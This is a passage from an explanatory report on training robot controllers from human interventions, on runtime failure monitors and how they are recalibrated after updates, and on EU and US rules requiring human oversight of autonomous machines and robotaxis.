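Every intervention is also an example of what the controller should have done. The main difficulty is deciding which parts of a corrected attempt to learn from. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a system that sorts recorded moments into four classes: original demonstrations, the robot's own actions, human interventions, and the robot's actions just before an intervention. The last class covers the 15 robot actions before each takeover, because the researchers assumed that their operator took about two seconds to react.

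Sirius gives the actions before a takeover no weight and raises interventions to half of the training data. Each moment's weight is the desired share of its class divided by the actual share. For example:

| Class | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Robot's own actions | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
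| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |

After three rounds of use and retraining, Sirius had the highest success rate of the methods compared on two simulated and two real tasks. On real robots, its results were 27 per cent better than the best earlier method's, and operators had to intervene less in each round. But each task had only one operator. If a nervous novice takes over from an arm that is doing well, Sirius discards two seconds of good behaviour as if it were a mistake.

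The same recordings can train a monitor. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, treated the moments before each takeover as examples of imminent failure. Their monitor simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and alerts the operator if at least five of the last ten moments looked likely to lead to failure. It also alerts the operator when a predicted state differs too much from the demonstrations. An operator watched continuously in the first round to supply the examples. On a real coffee-pod packing task, the robot and operator together succeeded in 83.5 per cent of attempts in the second round and 92.5 per cent in the third, compared with 50.9 and 57.5 per cent for *ThriftyDAgger*.

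A monitor trained like this learns what its operators regard as failure, including their blind spots. If they stop checking an arm, its failures enter the training data as normal operation, and the next monitor is less likely to flag them. The random reviews of unassisted attempts can therefore help keep the training data accurate, as well as the statistics.

*MILE* also learns from the moments when the person did nothing, using the model of intervention described above. On a real robot that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole, it reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts each. The method treats inaction as evidence about the robot's actions, which is reasonable when one person watches one robot, as in the experiment. But an operator supervising six robot arms may do nothing because they are looking elsewhere.

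Corrections can improve a controller more than the same number of full demonstrations, because they show it how to recover from its own mistakes. Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, tested this with a robot that had 45 seconds to scoop rice from one bowl into another. A controller trained on 20 demonstrations and 20 takeovers moved 35.4 grams on average, compared with 19.8 grams for one trained on 40 demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers, the controller moved 49.2 grams, compared with 41.0 for 60 demonstrations. Each average comes from ten trials, so the second difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers took only 466 seconds of recordings, compared with 869 seconds for the 60 demonstrations.

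In these experiments, the operator decided when to take over. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) makes that decision automatically. It finds training recordings with camera images similar to the current ones and checks whether the planned movements resemble what the robot or operator did there. If the images or the movements match poorly in two consecutive checks, it hands control to the operator. The controller keeps planning while the operator drives, and it gets control back once its plans match the recordings again.

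The table gives averages over seven tasks for two robot arms, including folding a towel and packing a box. Each method started from the same 30 demonstrations per task.

| Training data added | Success | Extra seconds of human control per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.9% | 0 |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 |
| Two rounds of takeovers chosen by a person | 68.6% | 180 |
| Two rounds of takeovers chosen by the monitor | 80.0% | 123 |

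The times leave out the hours a person spent watching. Tang and Zhi suggest that the monitor did better than the person because it handed control back sooner, which kept the corrections focused on what the controller couldn't yet do.

Whether to train on only the corrections or on complete corrected attempts remains an open question. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) found that complete attempts worked better for folding a box and hanging up a jacket. Average progress through the tasks rose from 6.82 to 79.77 per cent in two rounds, compared with 69.77 per cent when training on the corrections alone. Adding more attempts with interventions also brings diminishing returns. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), the first ten raised success from 69 to 78.5 per cent, but going from 40 to 50 added only 1.5 points.

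People's corrections are not always good examples to copy. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot. The supervisors tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and their corrections were worse than their full demonstrations. They also sometimes chose a different solution from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the other side. The method therefore rewards the robot for trying what people did without making it copy them closely. A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts, while one trained with a method that gave no such reward never completed the task.

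If people step in mostly when the robot stalls, their interventions will include few examples of sudden failures, such as a bag slipping from the gripper. The seeded failures from the acceptance test could provide more examples.

### After each update

Retraining a controller can make its monitor out of date. Many monitors use the controller's internal features or planned movements, and retraining changes both. Conformal calibration also loses its guarantee, because the calibration attempts came from the old controller. Retraining also removes some failures and may introduce others. The predecessor of *UniIntervene++* kept its intervention software fixed while the controller learned, and its human supervisors still had to step in, probably because the software did not cover all the new controller's failures.

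Tang and Zhi rebuild their monitor's set of recordings after every round of training, using the new controller's encoding of the images, and reset the thresholds before the robot goes back to work. But they calibrate on only six demonstrations per task, and their 5 per cent setting applies to individual checks, so more than 5 per cent of good attempts may set off an alarm.

Even a monitor that keeps its accuracy needs rechecking when the controller improves, because a larger share of its alarms will be false. If retraining cuts the failure rate in the earlier example from 5 to 2 per cent, the monitor will average 3.2 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones in an hour of 200 picks, and the share of alarms that are correct will fall from 46 to 25 per cent. Operators may conclude that the update broke the monitor. The break-even false-alarm rate also falls, so an alarm threshold that was worthwhile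 before the update may now waste time.

An update to the warehouse cell could go as follows:

1. The developers repeat the seeded failures with the new controller, including those that earlier updates fixed.
2. They record fresh successful attempts and set new thresholds. The 99 that a 1 per cent target requires take one arm about half an hour.
3. One arm runs the new controller while the other eleven keep the old one. About 340 picks, or less than two hours' work, usually reveal a fall in success from 95 to 90 per cent.
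4. The operators see recordings of the new controller's typical successes and failures, and learn how often its alarms are right.
5. The other arms receive the update. The old controller stays available together with its own monitor and threshold, because switching back only the controller would leave the two mismatched.

The briefing in step 4 is easy to skip when the screen looks the same after an update, but the clinicians in the labour ward study struggled just after the advice they received changed without warning. Waymo recertifies its remote staff every six months, and Zoox gives extra training when its tools or service area change. For learned controllers, the briefing should follow each update that changes how the robots fail, even if the next regular course is only a week away.

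### Laws and standards

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

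These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which are listed below with those for machinery.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
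| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products in Annex I, Section A | AI built into certain products that have their own safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | New machinery on the EU market, including robot arms and many mobile robots | 20 January 2027 |
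| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots (part 1) and the cells that use them (part 2) | Voluntary |

A learned controller does not by itself make a robot high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the amendment, so Article 14 may not apply directly to manufacturers of robot arms. The Act may still cover the warehouse cell, because Annex III includes software that assigns tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or evaluates their performance. A program that sends requests to operators based on their past accuracy, or scores operators on test cases, could fall into that class. Robotaxis that need EU type approval come under vehicle law instead.

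The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive and is more specific about autonomous machines. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Manufacturers must also make it possible to log changes to safety software for five years. It is less clear whether a controller counts as self-evolving if it changes only when engineers retrain and reload it. Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that alerts a person to dangerous situations and lets them start or stop the machine or bring it to a safe position. The regulation would probably cover a pavement delivery robot, but it excludes type-approved cars.

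ISO 10218 is an international standard that manufacturers and system builders can use to show they have dealt with the hazards of industrial robots. The 2025 edition includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people and adds cybersecurity requirements. The standard would apply to the warehouse cell's stops, speed limits and guarding, but not to robotaxis or pavement robots. A cell could meet the standard even if its operators approved every wrong proposal, so the acceptance test is still needed.

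As of March 2026, the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance of driverless vehicles, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the road safety regulator that month to investigate the companies' practices and said he was working on a bill. California already had narrower rules on training remote operators, and the federal exemption that lets Zoox demonstrate its purpose-built vehicles already set conditions for training and reporting.

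An industry group published voluntary guidance on remote assistance in 2023. Waymo had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme against this guidance in 2025. The audit included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company's policies and practices followed the guidance. Following the guidance didn't prevent the wrong answer in Austin in January 2026.
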